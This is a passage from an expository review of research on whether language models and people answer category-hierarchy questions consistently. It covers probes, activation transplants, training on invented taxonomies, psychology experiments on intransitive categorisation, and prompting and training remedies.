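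### Copying internal activity from one question to another

Rodriguez and colleagues also looked for the part of each model's internal activity that determines whether a property passes to a member. They tested this by copying activity from the model's processing of one question into its processing of another.

1. Choose a question whose correct answer is no, such as whether orchids are daxable given that birds are.
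2. Run the model on a question whose correct answer is yes, such as the one about robins, and record its internal activity.
3. Copy part of the recorded activity into the model while it processes the orchid question, leaving everything else alone.
4. Check whether the answer changes to yes.

If it does, the copied part probably carries something like "the second thing is a kind of the first". Distributed alignment search learns which part to copy by looking for directions in the model's activity, since a meaningful signal is often spread over many units. Rodriguez and colleagues trained it on 3,000 examples and tested it on the rest.

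At the best location in each model, the answer matched the one expected from the hierarchy in 80% to 90% of cases. The effect was strongest around the end of the second noun, in the middle layers. Because a technique this flexible might be able to force any result, a control experiment tested whether it could also make the models answer with the unrelated words "chart" and "view" instead of yes and no. The technique always did worse at this, which suggests that it had found something the models actually use.

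Rodriguez and colleagues then applied the same transplants only to the pairs where similarity and category conflict (dissimilar members and similar outsiders). With the word-sense measure, success fell slightly, from 86–90% to 81–85%. With SPoSE, it fell from 80–85% to 63–67%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. They conclude that category and similarity are entangled in these models, so the signal for "is a kind of" also carries information about resemblance.

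This is stronger evidence than the correlations because the experiment changes the model's activity and measures the effect. But it is not independent of the behavioural results, since the success rates on the full sets are within four points of the share of questions each model originally answered correctly. A transplant that perfectly copied a model's own judgment of category membership, including its mistakes, would also do worse on the pairs where the model makes the most mistakes. The drop therefore shows that the signal behind the answers partly reflects similarity. It does not rule out that the model has a representation of the hierarchy elsewhere that is less affected by similarity but isn't used to produce the answers.

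### Growing a hierarchy during training

With real categories, nobody knows exactly what a model's training text included about robins and birds. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Latent Taxonomies* by inventing the categories as well and adding them to the training text of Pythia (2023) and OLMo 2 (2024), two model families with public training data.

Their hierarchy had eight invented things, such as "bisder" and "ruper", at the bottom of a tree with three levels of branching. Each group in the tree had two properties that all its members shared. Two things in the same smallest group therefore shared six properties, two in the same half of the tree but different smallest groups shared four, and any others shared two. The text stated these properties in ordinary sentences but never named a group or mentioned the hierarchy. The sentences made up about 2–4%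 of the training text for 5,000 steps.

The test used one more property. The training text gave it to bisder but never to ruper, the other member of the same smallest group. Each of the six things outside the group had a different extra property of its own. Sobotka and colleagues then measured how probable the model found each of these properties for ruper. Their score, the induction advantage, is

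log p(bisder's property | ruper) − the average of log p(an outsider's property | ruper).

A score of zero means that the model is no more inclined to borrow a property from within the group than from outside it.

Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B both developed a clear preference for bisder's property through ordinary next-word prediction alone. Removing the shared properties from the training text eliminated the preference, so it depended on the models having learned the grouping.

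This is inference from one member of a group to another, which is weaker than strict inheritance. If all birds have a property, robins must have it, but if robins have a property, sparrows may well have it but need not. A model that never extended bisder's property to ruper would therefore not contradict itself. The experiment also does not test inference from group to member, because the training text explicitly gave every shared property to every member of its group. It shows how a model can come to treat things as belonging together, which inheritance requires, but not that the model applies the inheritance rule.

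The tree was also visible in the models' internal activity. Sobotka and colleagues took the activity for each of the eight names from a middle or later layer and grouped the names by similarity. This recovered the hierarchy perfectly for OLMo 2 1B and almost perfectly for Pythia 160M after training, but not before. The grouping method always pairs items into a balanced tree, which is the correct shape, but eight names can be arranged in such a tree in 315 ways, so a perfect match by chance is unlikely.

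Models trained on more ordinary text before being trained on the hierarchy generalised over it more strongly. Surprisingly, larger models generalised less. With the same amount of training on the hierarchy, the induction advantage was smaller in Pythia 2.8B than in Pythia 70M, and smaller in OLMo 2 7B than in OLMo 2 1B. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models can memorise each fact separately and so have less need to compress the facts into groups. The larger Pythia models did memorise the facts faster, which supports this explanation.

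This does not show that larger models are less consistent. A model that learns each fact but makes no guess about ruper is cautious rather than illogical. The models also differed in learning rate, because each kept the rate from its original training run. In practice, developers also train larger models on more data, and the researchers acknowledge that larger models may need more exposure before they generalise.

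Sobotka and colleagues also trained models on one hierarchy and then on a second that sorted the same names into different groups. The models gradually lost the first grouping and learned the second less well than models trained on it from scratch. Even when no second grouping replaced it, the first faded within a few hundred training steps once the sentences about it stopped. Real training text classifies the same things in many partly conflicting ways, such as by scientific and culinary categories, so similar interference could leave a model with no single hierarchy to be consistent with. This is speculation, because the invented hierarchies were tiny and had no exceptions.

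A prompt could also override what a model had learned. After training Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B on one grouping, the researchers filled the prompt with sentences that implied another. As the sentences accumulated, both models came to extend new properties according to the prompt's grouping. This is useful when the trained grouping is out of date, but it also means that a model can follow different hierarchies in different conversations, much as ChatGPT did with glaciers.

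### Looking for is-a relations inside models

Researchers have also looked for hierarchies in models' internal activity, usually with a probe. A probe is a small program that learns to predict, from the model's internal representations of two words, whether one is a kind of the other. If the probe succeeds on new words, the representations must contain some information about the relation.

The early work used BERT (2018), and its results depended greatly on which words were new. Ravichander and colleagues tested BERT on singular and plural sentences and also trained a probe. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) later reviewed this work in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*. They reported that the probe's accuracy was above 90% when only the broader word was new to the probe, but below 60%, close to chance, when both words were. The probe had apparently learned facts about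 particular words rather than a general sign of the is-a relation. Ravichander and colleagues warned that high accuracy on such a test does not show that BERT understands a concept.

Lin and Ng (2022), in *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?*, found that a probe's predictions were not always transitive. When the probe correctly predicted that A is a B and that B is a C, it also predicted that A is a C about 80% of the time.

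Cao and colleagues point out that earlier probes were trained on indirect links, such as robin to animal, as well as direct ones, so they could learn transitivity from the examples instead of finding it in the model. The 2026 study trained its probes only on direct links and tested them on chains of up to nine links. It also used separate words for training and testing, and subtracted the score of a probe trained on random numbers. The table shows the resulting scores, where zero means no better than the random probe. The direction test checks whether swapping the two words makes the probe predict the reverse relation.

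| Model | Direct link to a broader concept | Direction | Indirect links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| ModernBERT-large (2024) | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| LLaDA 8B (2025) | 0.19 | 0.04 | −0.02 |

All the scores are low, and those for indirect links shrink as the chain gets longer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score stays above 0.10 for chains of up to six links and drops below zero at nine. If a model stored its hierarchy as an ontology does, chain length would not affect the scores.

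The scores may understate what the models contain, because the main results come from each model's final layer. Sobotka and colleagues chose middle layers because earlier research had found more information about meaning there. A more complicated probe might also find more, but it would be harder to tell whether the structure was in the model or in the probe.

Xiong (2026) is more optimistic in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*. Xiong describes each concept by its attributes, such as having feathers or laying eggs, and derives the is-a relation from them. Each attribute corresponds to a direction in the model's internal space, and a concept has the attribute if it lies far enough along that direction. A is a kind of B if A has all of B's attributes. Concepts defined this way form a lattice, a hierarchy in which any two concepts have a closest shared broader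 concept and a closest shared narrower one.

Xiong used this method on Llama 3.1 8B (2024), Gemma 7B (2024) and Mistral 7B (2023) to predict the is-a links in five parts of WordNet, a large hand-built hierarchy of English word meanings. The F1 scores ranged from 57% to 77% and were generally higher for animals, plants and food than for events and kinds of thought. Larger versions of Llama 3 did better, especially on these abstract concepts.

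These numbers are much higher than those of Cao and colleagues, partly because Xiong did not subtract a random baseline. Subtracting one for Llama 3.1 8B leaves a margin of 18 to 42 points, depending on the domain, which is not far from the 25 points that Cao and colleagues found for direct links. However, the two tasks are quite different. Xiong's method also relied on GPT-4o (2024) to label which concepts have which attributes, and those labels determined the directions.

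Xiong proves that a lattice exists, but the proof adds nothing to the evidence about language models, because any table of things and attributes, even one filled in at random, produces a lattice. Transitivity holds in this lattice by definition, because if A has all of B's attributes and B has all of C's, then A has all of C's. But the score Xiong uses to predict links is a matter of degree, so it need not be transitive. A might have most of B's attributes, and B most of C's, while A has only a few of C's.

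### Why a recoverable hierarchy does not guarantee consistent answers

A successful probe shows that a model's activity contains information about a hierarchy, but not that the model uses it to answer a question, because the probe is a separate program trained to find that information. The answer also depends on other things, such as the similarity of the two concepts, the wording and whatever the prompt mentioned last. When these favour a different answer from the category relation, a small change can alter the model's answer. For example, OLMo 2 1B, whose tree was recovered perfectly, tended to favour some continuations over others rather than following a rule that determined every answer.

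*Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models* (Manino, Rozanova and colleagues, 2022) compared the internal representations of a version of RoBERTa (2019) with its answers. The model had been trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A probe on its second-to-last layer identified whether one word was broader than another with 98.8% accuracy. This information should largely have determined the model's answers, because the test sentences differed only in those words. For instance, "there was no apple" follows from "there was no fruit" because apples are fruit.

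Manino and colleagues compared pairs of such problems. If the model's internal activity indicated more strongly in one problem than in the other that the first word was broader, its final score should have shifted accordingly. The score moved the wrong way in 40.6% of about 9 million comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. For sentences with words like "no", which reverse the direction of the inference, the figure was 51.9%.

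The 40.6% figure somewhat exaggerates the problem. Many of the comparisons had no clear right order, for example when the first word was equally clearly the broader one in both problems, and even a perfectly logical model would get about half of these wrong. But this doesn't explain why the model did so much worse on sentences with "no" than on the others, for which the figure was 31.2%. The model had the same information about the words in both cases but used it less well in the sentences with "no".

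Manino and colleagues also tested a model based on XLM-RoBERTa (2019) that classifies the relation between two words. When it accepted the first two links in a chain of English words, it rejected the third 72.3% of the time. The failure rate in Lin and Ng's probe was much lower, roughly 20%, but Lin and Ng counted chains whose first two links were true. Manino and colleagues drew words at random and kept any chain whose first two links the model accepted. Many of those links were probably false, so rejecting the third may often have been the model's only correct answer.

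## How people answer the same kinds of question

Tests of language models usually count an answer as a mistake if it breaks the rules of set inclusion. Models learn from text that people wrote, so it matters whether people follow these rules. Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s and found that people often break the rules.

### Is human memory a hierarchy?

In 1969, the psychologists Allan Collins and Ross Quillian proposed that people store concepts much as an ontology does. As Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic explain in *Semantic Memory Redux*, is-a links would join terrier to dog and dog to mammal, and each property would be stored at the highest level where it applies. "Breathes" is stored under "animal", so a person would follow the links upwards to work out that Airedale terriers breathe. Quillian's version also allowed exceptions, so a note under "penguin" that penguins do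 not fly would override the general rule under "bird".

If people follow links, longer chains should take more time, so people should confirm that an Airedale is a dog faster than that it is an animal. Collins and Quillian found this delay, but later researchers often did not. Typicality had a more reliable effect, since people are quicker to confirm that a typical member, such as a robin, belongs to its category. This effect fits a rival theory, in which people compare the features of two concepts instead of following links.

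Familiar categories make it hard to test the theories against each other, because someone may have learned directly that whales are mammals. Murphy and colleagues therefore taught people invented hierarchies, such as nested categories of artificial bugs. The predicted delay appeared only in the fourth experiment, where people memorised pairs of category names. The researchers conclude that people can store a hierarchy and reason from it, but find this difficult and avoid it when they can.

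People infer a thing's properties from a broader category when they know nothing else about it. If a friend gets a new kind of dog called a muffelet, you can guess that it has four legs and probably barks. A person asked about a category might recall the answer, compare features or infer it from a broader category, and these methods won't always give the same answer.

### Borderline members

In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 students to decide whether each of 540 things belonged to a category, such as whether an apple is a fruit. The students made the same decisions again in a second session. Another 24 students rated how typical each thing was of the category.

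The students agreed with each other and with their own earlier answers about very typical members, such as a chair as furniture, and about clear outsiders, such as a cucumber. But for things in between, such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often changed their answers.

Borderline cases can lead people to accept a contradiction. *Thinking intuitively* (Hampton, 2012) describes an experiment in which Alxatib and Pelletier showed people a picture of men of different heights. 45% agreed that one of the men was "tall and not tall". Of the 16 people who rejected both "tall" and "not tall" separately, 11 accepted "tall and not tall".

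Hampton, Dubois and Yeh found no sign that a technical context, which calls for precision, made people's categories more all-or-none than a practical context did.

### Chairs, car seats and furniture

Transitivity can fail even when people are confident about every answer. Hampton (1982), in *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, asked 20 students about 80 objects in five groups: beds, chairs, lamps, shelves and cases. The students judged whether each object belonged to its group, and whether the objects and the groups were furniture. When a student had accepted the group as furniture, the answers broke transitivity 22% of the time. For example, a student might accept that a car seat is a chair and that a chair is furniture, but deny that a car seat is furniture. In a second experiment, with 22 students, 121 objects and eight broad categories, the rate was 21.2%.

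The table gives some of the objects that produced this pattern. It counts only people who accepted the second link.

| Object | Links accepted | Conclusion denied | People with this pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulture | It is a bird; birds are pets | It is a pet | 17 of 17 |
| Big Ben | It is a clock; clocks are furniture | It is furniture | 14 of 15 |
| Car headlight | It is a lamp; lamps are furniture | It is furniture | 15 of 18 |
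| Husky in a sled team | It is a dog; dogs are pets | It is a pet | 12 of 22 |
| Car seat | It is a chair; chairs are furniture | It is furniture | 10 of 20 |

In Hampton's study, people broke transitivity systematically. For most groups, the same objects caused the effect in different halves of the sample, which would not happen if people were making random slips. The overall rates do not show how often people break transitivity in everyday life, because Hampton picked the objects to produce the effect and expected a rate of about 25%.

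Some of these failures may come from words with two meanings. A rocky ledge is a shelf only in a loose sense, so a person could call it a shelf without thinking of the living-room kind. If so, people who stick to one meaning should deny that the ledge is a shelf. Hampton checked 44 objects on which the students disagreed. In the answers that did not break transitivity, students put the object in neither category 230 times and in both categories 232 times. He concludes that double meanings could explain the failures for at most about half of the objects.

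His own explanation is that people judge by similarity. A car seat resembles a chair because both have a back and people sit on them, while a chair resembles other furniture because it has legs and is found in homes. Those are different features, so a car seat may have little in common with furniture. The similarity effects that Rodriguez and colleagues found in language models could make chains of category judgments inconsistent in the same way.

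At the end of the second experiment, the students again rated general statements such as "clocks are furniture". They were as willing to accept them as before, even though they had just judged the counterexamples. Hampton does not consider this illogical. He thinks people take "chairs are furniture" to mean that chairs are *typically* furniture, and that most would say no if someone showed them the counterexamples and asked whether *all* chairs are furniture.

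### All sofas, but not all handmade sofas

The word "all" should rule out the typical reading. Steven Sloman used it in experiments during the 1990s, summarised in *The Inverse Conjunction Fallacy* (Jönsson and Hampton, 2006). People found "all birds have ulnars, therefore all robins have ulnars" a stronger argument than the same argument starting from "all animals". When told that all animals use a certain chemical in their nerves, they were also more convinced that all mammals use it than that all reptiles do. Anyone who accepts that robins and reptiles are animals should find all of these arguments certain. But people can rate one argument weaker than another without denying its conclusion.

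Jönsson and Hampton gave students pairs of statements such as "All sofas have backrests" and "All uncomfortable handmade sofas have backrests", with about 18 other sentences separating the two statements in each pair. In the 21 usable sets of answers, students accepted the general statement 210 times and rejected the specific version in 56 of those cases (27%).

Careless answering cannot explain all of this. If it did, students would have shown the reverse pattern just as often, rejecting the general statement and accepting the specific one, but that happened only about 21 times. Nor did many people doubt that the specific items belonged to the category. Another group of 21 students accepted 90% of statements like "All uncomfortable handmade sofas are sofas".

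Stronger wording made little difference. In an experiment with 69 students, some versions of the statements replaced "all" with "every single" or "100%", or added "always". Across all versions, students accepted 72% of the general statements and 60% of the specific ones. When 18 students saw the two statements side by side, they judged the general one more likely about half the time and the specific one 4% of the time.

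*Default Inheritance in Modified Statements* calls the sofa pattern clearly fallacious but attributes much of the apparent irrationality in such experiments to how the task presents the material. This seems plausible, because mentioning that a sofa is uncomfortable and handmade suggests that these details matter and may bring to mind a sofa without a backrest. If so, the student's first answer was the mistake, since such sofas exist.

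### Telling an exception from a contradiction

*Know your exceptions* (2024) distinguishes universal generalisations, which a single counterexample refutes, from defeasible ones, which allow exceptions. Generics such as "birds fly" are defeasible and do not specify how many birds fly. Whether people accept a generic does not depend only on how many members of the category fit it. In a 2012 review, Hampton points out that people accept "mosquitoes carry malaria", although few mosquitoes do, but not "Canadians are right-handed", although most Canadians are.

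Reasoning with defeasible rules, which allow exceptions, still has standards. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists patterns of inference for testing models. In the simplest, birds fly and Tweety is a bird, so Tweety presumably flies. In the "penguin principle", birds fly, penguins don't, all penguins are birds and Tweety is a penguin. The right conclusion is that Tweety does not fly, because the more specific rule takes precedence. In another pattern, heavy blocks are usually on the table but one of them might not be, and the rule should still apply to the others.

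These constructed answers show how a default with an exception differs from a contradiction.

| Answers given together | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Birds fly: yes. Penguins are birds: yes. Penguins fly: no. | A default with an exception |
| Birds fly: yes. Robins are birds: yes. Robins fly: no. | A factual error, but no contradiction |
| Every bird can fly: yes. Every penguin is a bird: yes. Every penguin can fly: no. | A contradiction |
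| Every bird can fly: yes. Some birds cannot fly: yes. | A contradiction |

Repeating the general question with "every" may not be enough to establish a contradiction, because people also tend to accept statements such as "all ducks lay eggs", even though only adult females do. A follow-up question about whether there are any exceptions would be clearer. Someone who says that every bird can fly and also that some birds cannot has contradicted themselves.

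The distinction matters for the IBM question clusters, because only one of the four wordings says "every". A person could sensibly agree that a chair is a type of furniture but deny that every kind of chair is a kind of furniture, because of car seats. Under the test, that cluster would count as inconsistent. Mixed answers about whether pediatric surgeons are surgeons are much harder to defend, because there are no exceptions.

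### Language models and generics

*Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024) tests whether models still judge a generic such as "Birds fly" to be accurate after being told that penguins do not fly. The models included Llama 2, Zephyr, OpenHermes 2.5 and Starling, all from 2023. On a set of common-sense generics, the models agreed considerably less often when told about an exception.

The paper compares this to nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new information can lead a person to withdraw a conclusion. But learning that penguins don't fly should make someone withdraw the conclusion that a particular penguin flies, not the generic "birds fly", which is true despite the exception. A model that rejects "birds fly" after penguins are mentioned may be treating it as a claim about every bird.

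The other results are harder to justify. Agreement also dropped, though by less, when the prompt gave an example that fitted the generic. Hearing about a bird that flies is no reason to doubt that "birds fly", whether the statement is read strictly or loosely. Randomly chosen examples lowered agreement too, most noticeably for Llama 2 and Zephyr. When a model had originally rejected a generic, confirming examples made it more likely to agree, as expected.

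These models were small by current standards, and the results may not apply to newer ones. But the results do suggest a useful control, adding an irrelevant or supporting sentence as well as an exception. Otherwise, a researcher could mistake general instability for sensitivity to exceptions.

### Comparing human and model concepts

Suresh and colleagues made an early direct comparison of people and models in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023). They used three standard psychological methods to estimate which concepts each treats as similar. People's answers produced much the same structure with all three methods. The structures from models' answers each resembled the human ones, but agreed less well with each other across methods. This inconsistency is in the overall arrangement of concepts, rather than between contradictory yes-or-no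 answers.

Later studies have compared more models but have not repeated that test across tasks. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised three classic data sets, including McCloskey and Glucksberg's, which together contain 1,049 items in 34 categories. They examined more than 40 models, from BERT (2018) to 2025 versions of Gemma and Phi.

When the items were grouped by how close together they lay in each model's internal representations, the groups matched human categories fairly well, with an average score of about 0.55 at each model's best layer, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The match with typicality was much weaker. In most models of the type that chat assistants use, the closeness of an item to its category's name had a correlation below 0.15 with people's ratings of how typical the item was. The correlation was higher for BERT, at 0.38.

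Shani and colleagues conclude that models capture the boundaries of categories but lose much of the human detail within them. If the same were true of models' answers, they should be *less* prone than people to treat penguins as doubtful birds. But the study measured internal representations, mostly of single words, and could not include closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude. By contrast, a 2024 study that asked ChatGPT directly found that its typicality ratings came fairly close to people's, at 0.60 to 0.64.

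In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of everyday things for 187 categories, such as dog or fir. They then gave eight open models from 2023 and 2024 the same task and compared the answers.

On average, only 67% of the models' examples appeared anywhere in a large collection of Italian web text. Llama 3.1 70B (2024) did best, with 82%, but it also invented examples such as "red California fir" by extending the pattern of real names. Even among the examples that did appear there, the ones models produced most readily were rarely the ones people produced most readily. The best match was Mistral NeMo 12B (2024), whose top five examples overlapped with people's by 24%.

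A model can understand a category and still overlap little with people's answers. For dogs, NeMo listed the beagle and Siberian husky, while people favoured the dachshund and chihuahua, all of which are dog breeds. The study compares models with the pooled answers of many people, so it does not show how closely one person's answers would match everyone else's.

In a second task, more relevant to hierarchies, Pedrotti and colleagues gave the models lists of examples that people had given and checked which category made the sentence "these are types of ..." most probable. The models picked the right one of 187 narrow categories, such as fir, 84% to 98% of the time, but the right one of just 12 broad categories, such as plant, only 38% to 64% of the time. The wording of everyday text may explain this gap more simply than a failure to move up the hierarchy. The Italian for "Christmas tree" contains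 the word for fir, and people seldom write that a Christmas tree is a type of plant. The same models might still have answered yes if asked whether a Christmas tree is a plant.

### Do models fail where people would not?

One view is that models have picked up people's loose use of concepts from human text. Like people, they rely on similarity, treat general statements as defaults that allow exceptions, and answer inconsistently about vague categories. The high inconsistency on music genres in IBM's 2025 tests fits this view, since people also dispute many of those categories.

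The opposing view is that models contradict themselves even in clear cases, where a competent person would not. For example, the Claude model correctly identified third cousins and then marked its own answer wrong, even though such kinship terms have exact definitions. Similarly, a model accepted a pediatric surgeon as a surgeon under one wording but not another. McCloskey and Glucksberg found that people are consistent on clear cases, so the vagueness of human concepts does not justify these answers.

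But people make mistakes on clear cases too. When Jönsson and Hampton checked that people accept handmade sofas as sofas, they included ten control statements such as "All crunchy red apples are apples". Students rejected these statements 6% of the time. If each answer had an independent 6% chance of being wrong, a cluster of four answers would be mixed about 22% of the time, which is more than the roughly 10% that IBM reported for models in 2025.

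That comparison makes the models look better than it should, though. All of the rejections came from five of the 21 students, who must have rejected about a quarter of the control statements each. The other 16 made no mistakes. An average over all 21 would therefore describe neither group, and someone choosing between a model and a careful human expert would want to compare the model with the 16.

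The two views probably each explain some of the failures. To find out how many, researchers could ask people to rate how clearly A belongs to B for every link in a question set, then plot the models' inconsistency against those ratings. If the models' inconsistency only reflected people's own, their mixed answers should cluster around the middle of the scale, as people's do. Mixed answers at either end, where the answer is clear to people, would support the second view. IBM's published rates are for whole domains, which is too coarse for this comparison.

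The strict rules are therefore a fair standard for questions that say "every" and concern categories with clear members, but a poor one for "is a chair a type of furniture?" until the tester has established that the person or model means every chair.

### What a matched human baseline would require

Hampton's 22%, Jönsson and Hampton's 27% and IBM's 10% come from different questions, so we can't use them to tell whether people or models are more consistent. For a matched baseline, people would need to get the same clusters of questions as the models, with the same wording and the same allowed answers. Each participant would need to answer every question in a cluster, because pooling answers from different people would count their disagreements as inconsistency.

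People also remember their earlier answers, whereas a model usually answers each question in a fresh conversation. Spreading a cluster of related questions over several sessions would reduce this advantage. Repeating some questions word for word would show how much people's answers vary even when the wording stays the same, and the same questions should be repeated for the models.

The participants would have to know the subject. Most adults could answer questions about dishes or home appliances, but the medical questions need participants who know what a hepatologist is. Easy control questions would identify inattentive participants, and the study should report results both with and without those participants. A separate group could rate how clear each link is, as in McCloskey and Glucksberg's study.

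About 400 independent results would be enough to estimate a rate of 10% to within three percentage points, so nobody would need to answer all 6,000 clusters. A study would need more than 400 results in practice, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

The human experiments described here cover parts of this design. McCloskey and Glucksberg repeated their questions, Hampton tested chains, and Jönsson and Hampton tested inheritance with explicit universal statements. None used IBM's clusters, and neither Shani and colleagues nor Pedrotti and colleagues put the same yes-or-no questions to people and models. The closest comparison is probably between Jönsson and Hampton's 27% and the 36% of property clusters that most models failed in IBM's 2024 test. Even these figures measure very different things. The human figure depends on two answers about deliberately odd subcategories,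 while a model could fail a property cluster with one inconsistent answer out of eight about ordinary subcategories.

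## Prompts and training that reduce contradictions

Researchers can test a remedy for contradictions by asking a model a set of questions, changing the prompt or the training, and asking the same questions again. They need to score consistency and accuracy separately, because a remedy can improve one and harm the other. They also need a control, such as extra text unrelated to the questions. Most published tests lack either the separate scores or the control.

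### Adding the missed facts to the prompt

In 2024 Uceda-Sosa and colleagues retested the nine models from 2022 and 2023 that they had questioned about medical specialists. They used a program to turn questions the models had missed into statements, so "Is every orthopedic surgeon a surgeon?" became "every orthopedic surgeon is a surgeon". They then added the same statements to every model's prompt and asked the 119 clusters of questions again. Tailoring the statements to each model worked about equally well.

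The overall rate fell from 41.18% to 14.29% for the weakest model, Flan-T5-XL, and from 9.24% to 5.04% for the best, Mistral 7B Instruct. It fell for all nine models but never reached zero. The table totals the nine models' results for each kind of cluster, converted from the paper's percentages.

| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed single-link clusters (of 864) | 207 (24%) | 86 (10%) |
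| Mixed path clusters (of 108) | 21 (19%) | 3 (3%) |
| Mixed property clusters (of 99) | 39 (39%) | 14 (14%) |
| Uniformly wrong single-link clusters (of 864) | 15 (1.7%) | 6 (0.7%) |

Consistency and accuracy both improved, since there were fewer clusters with mixed answers and fewer with only wrong answers. But the gains were uneven. Mistral 7B stopped giving mixed answers on path and property clusters, while the number of single-link clusters with mixed answers rose from four to six.

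The main problem is that the added statements contained the answers. A model that reads "every orthopedic surgeon is a surgeon" and is then asked whether every orthopedic surgeon is a surgeon only has to copy. The trial therefore shows that these models usually used the information in the prompt, not that they became better at reasoning about hierarchies. A harder test would state only the direct links and ask about the links that follow from them. The remaining failures are more surprising than the improvement, because some models may have contradicted statements in the prompt.

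Extra context did not always help. On the small finance hierarchy, the share of mixed clusters rose from 6.0% to 9.3% for Llama 2 13B, from 6.0% to 10.7% for Llama 2 70B and from 1.2% to 6.7% for Mistral 7B. The paper also marks Falcon 180B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct as worse, but its percentages for those two fall. The "before" percentages correspond to 84 clusters and the "after" percentages to 75, so the comparison is rough. Uceda-Sosa and colleagues think the worse results are probably not statistically significant. The three models whose percentages rose had few mixed clusters to begin with, which left little room for improvement.

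### Definitions or structure

If stating the answer is too easy, a prompt could instead supply information from which the model has to work it out. Ji, Shen and colleagues, in *LLM-Hype* (2025), compared four ways of asking whether one concept is a kind of another:

- the question alone;
- the question with a definition of each concept;
- the question with each concept's place in the hierarchy, such as its parents, subclasses or instances;
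- the question with both definitions and structure.

They used five sets of 40 questions, half with the answer yes and half with the answer no. Two sets covered animals and people and came from DBpedia, a knowledge graph extracted from Wikipedia. The other three covered the environment, food and science.

The study included 12 models, but only a few received all four prompts. Adding definitions gave the best accuracy for GPT-4 (2023) and DeepSeek R1 (2025). Adding only structure was the least effective change, and it clearly hurt DeepSeek R1 and GPT-3.5 (2022). GLM-4 (2024), by contrast, did best with definitions and structure together. On the environment questions, the two prompts with structure cut its errors from 12 to 6 and 8.

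Most of the errors came from technical terms such as "defoliation" and "seismic monitoring", while the questions about animals and people were nearly all easy. *Are Large Language Models a Good Replacement of Taxonomies?* (2024) similarly found models reliable on common taxonomies and weaker on specialised ones, such as those of species and languages. Definitions probably help most with words that were rare in a model's training data.

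All 12 models answered only the plain question and the version with everything added, on 40 cases that at least one model had previously got wrong. For most of them, the extra information reduced errors where the right answer was no and increased errors where it was yes. DeepSeek V3 (2024) went from nine errors to one on the false links and from two to eleven on the true ones. These counts add up to 23, but the paper's table of totals lists only 16 errors for the model. The change looks more like a greater tendency to answer no than a better grasp of the hierarchy. In a test where the answer for most clusters is no, the same shift could look like an improvement in consistency.

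Ji and colleagues scored each answer separately and did not check whether a model's answers agreed with each other, so their results are evidence only about accuracy.

### A second look with a medical ontology

Looking up definitions only when the model is unsure takes less computation than looking them up every time. Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) tried this on multiple-choice medical questions in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, using SNOMED CT, a large ontology of clinical terms.

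1. The model sees the question and all its options and writes out its reasoning without choosing an answer.
2. It judges each option separately as true, false or unknown, using only that reasoning.
3. If it marks an option unknown, a program looks up the definition and synonyms of the relevant term in SNOMED CT.
4. The model judges all the options again with this information.

On 1,000 questions with 3,996 options in total, the second look raised the accuracy of GPT-5.5 (2026) from 92.0% to 96.2%. When the researchers repeated the judgments without definitions, accuracy rose by only 0.2 percentage points. They conclude that the gain came from the ontology rather than the second look.

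The comparison is weaker than it seems because the 4.2 comes from all 1,000 questions, while the 0.2 comes from a subset of 100, on which one judgment changed from wrong to right.

The counts also don't fit the explanation well. GPT-5.5 marked 95 options unknown and got 64 of them right on the second attempt, which accounts for only 1.6 of the 4.2 points. The rest of the gain must come from options it had already marked true or false, for which the program looked up nothing. DeepSeek R1 marked only 14 options unknown, so at most 14 questions, with about 56 options, should have gone to the second stage. Correcting all of those options would add 1.4 points, less than the reported gain of 2.3.

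One possible explanation is the prompt used in the second stage. The main text describes this stage as judging each option in isolation, but the prompt in the appendix instructs the model to compare all the options and mark exactly one as true. That instruction alone could correct many answers. If the repeat without definitions used a different prompt, the trial did not isolate the effect of the definitions.

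The instruction also matters for consistency. When only one option can be correct, marking two as true is a contradiction, and a prompt that requires exactly one true answer rules it out. Ranjan and colleagues could have counted these contradictions before and after adding the instruction, but they measured only accuracy.

### Training the two roles to agree

Training, unlike prompting, changes the model itself. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trained models to close the gap between generating an answer and validating it. In one example of this gap, Gemma 2 2B (2024) completed "Olives are a kind of" with "fruit" but said no when asked whether olives are fruit.

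Their measure of the gap covers all the candidate answers, not just the ones that a model would actually produce. For the pair "poodle" and "mammal", they record two numbers:

- the generator score, the log-odds that the model continues "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal";
- the validator score, the log-odds that it answers yes rather than no to "Is it true that a poodle is a mammal?"

They do this for many true and false pairs and calculate the correlation between the two scores, where 100 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly. The is-a pairs come from the same collection as those in the earlier experiment on whether robins are daxable.

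Training works on two pairs at a time.

1. Choose two pairs whose generator scores differ by at least a set margin. Call the one with the higher score w and the other l.
2. Ask the validator question about each and record the probability of yes.
3. Adjust the weights to make yes more probable for w than for l.
4. Repeat with other pairs.

The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

L = −log σ(β[log p(yes | w) − log p(yes | l)]),

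where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β controls how strongly the loss reacts to a difference. When β is 1, this simplifies to −log[p(yes | w)/(p(yes | w) + p(yes | l))]. Suppose that the generator favours w, but the validator gives yes a probability of 0.6 for w and 0.9 for l. The loss is −log 0.4, or about 0.92. If training swaps the two probabilities, it falls to −log 0.6, or about 0.51.

The formula contains no correct answers. It rewards the validator for agreeing with the generator, even when the generator is wrong.

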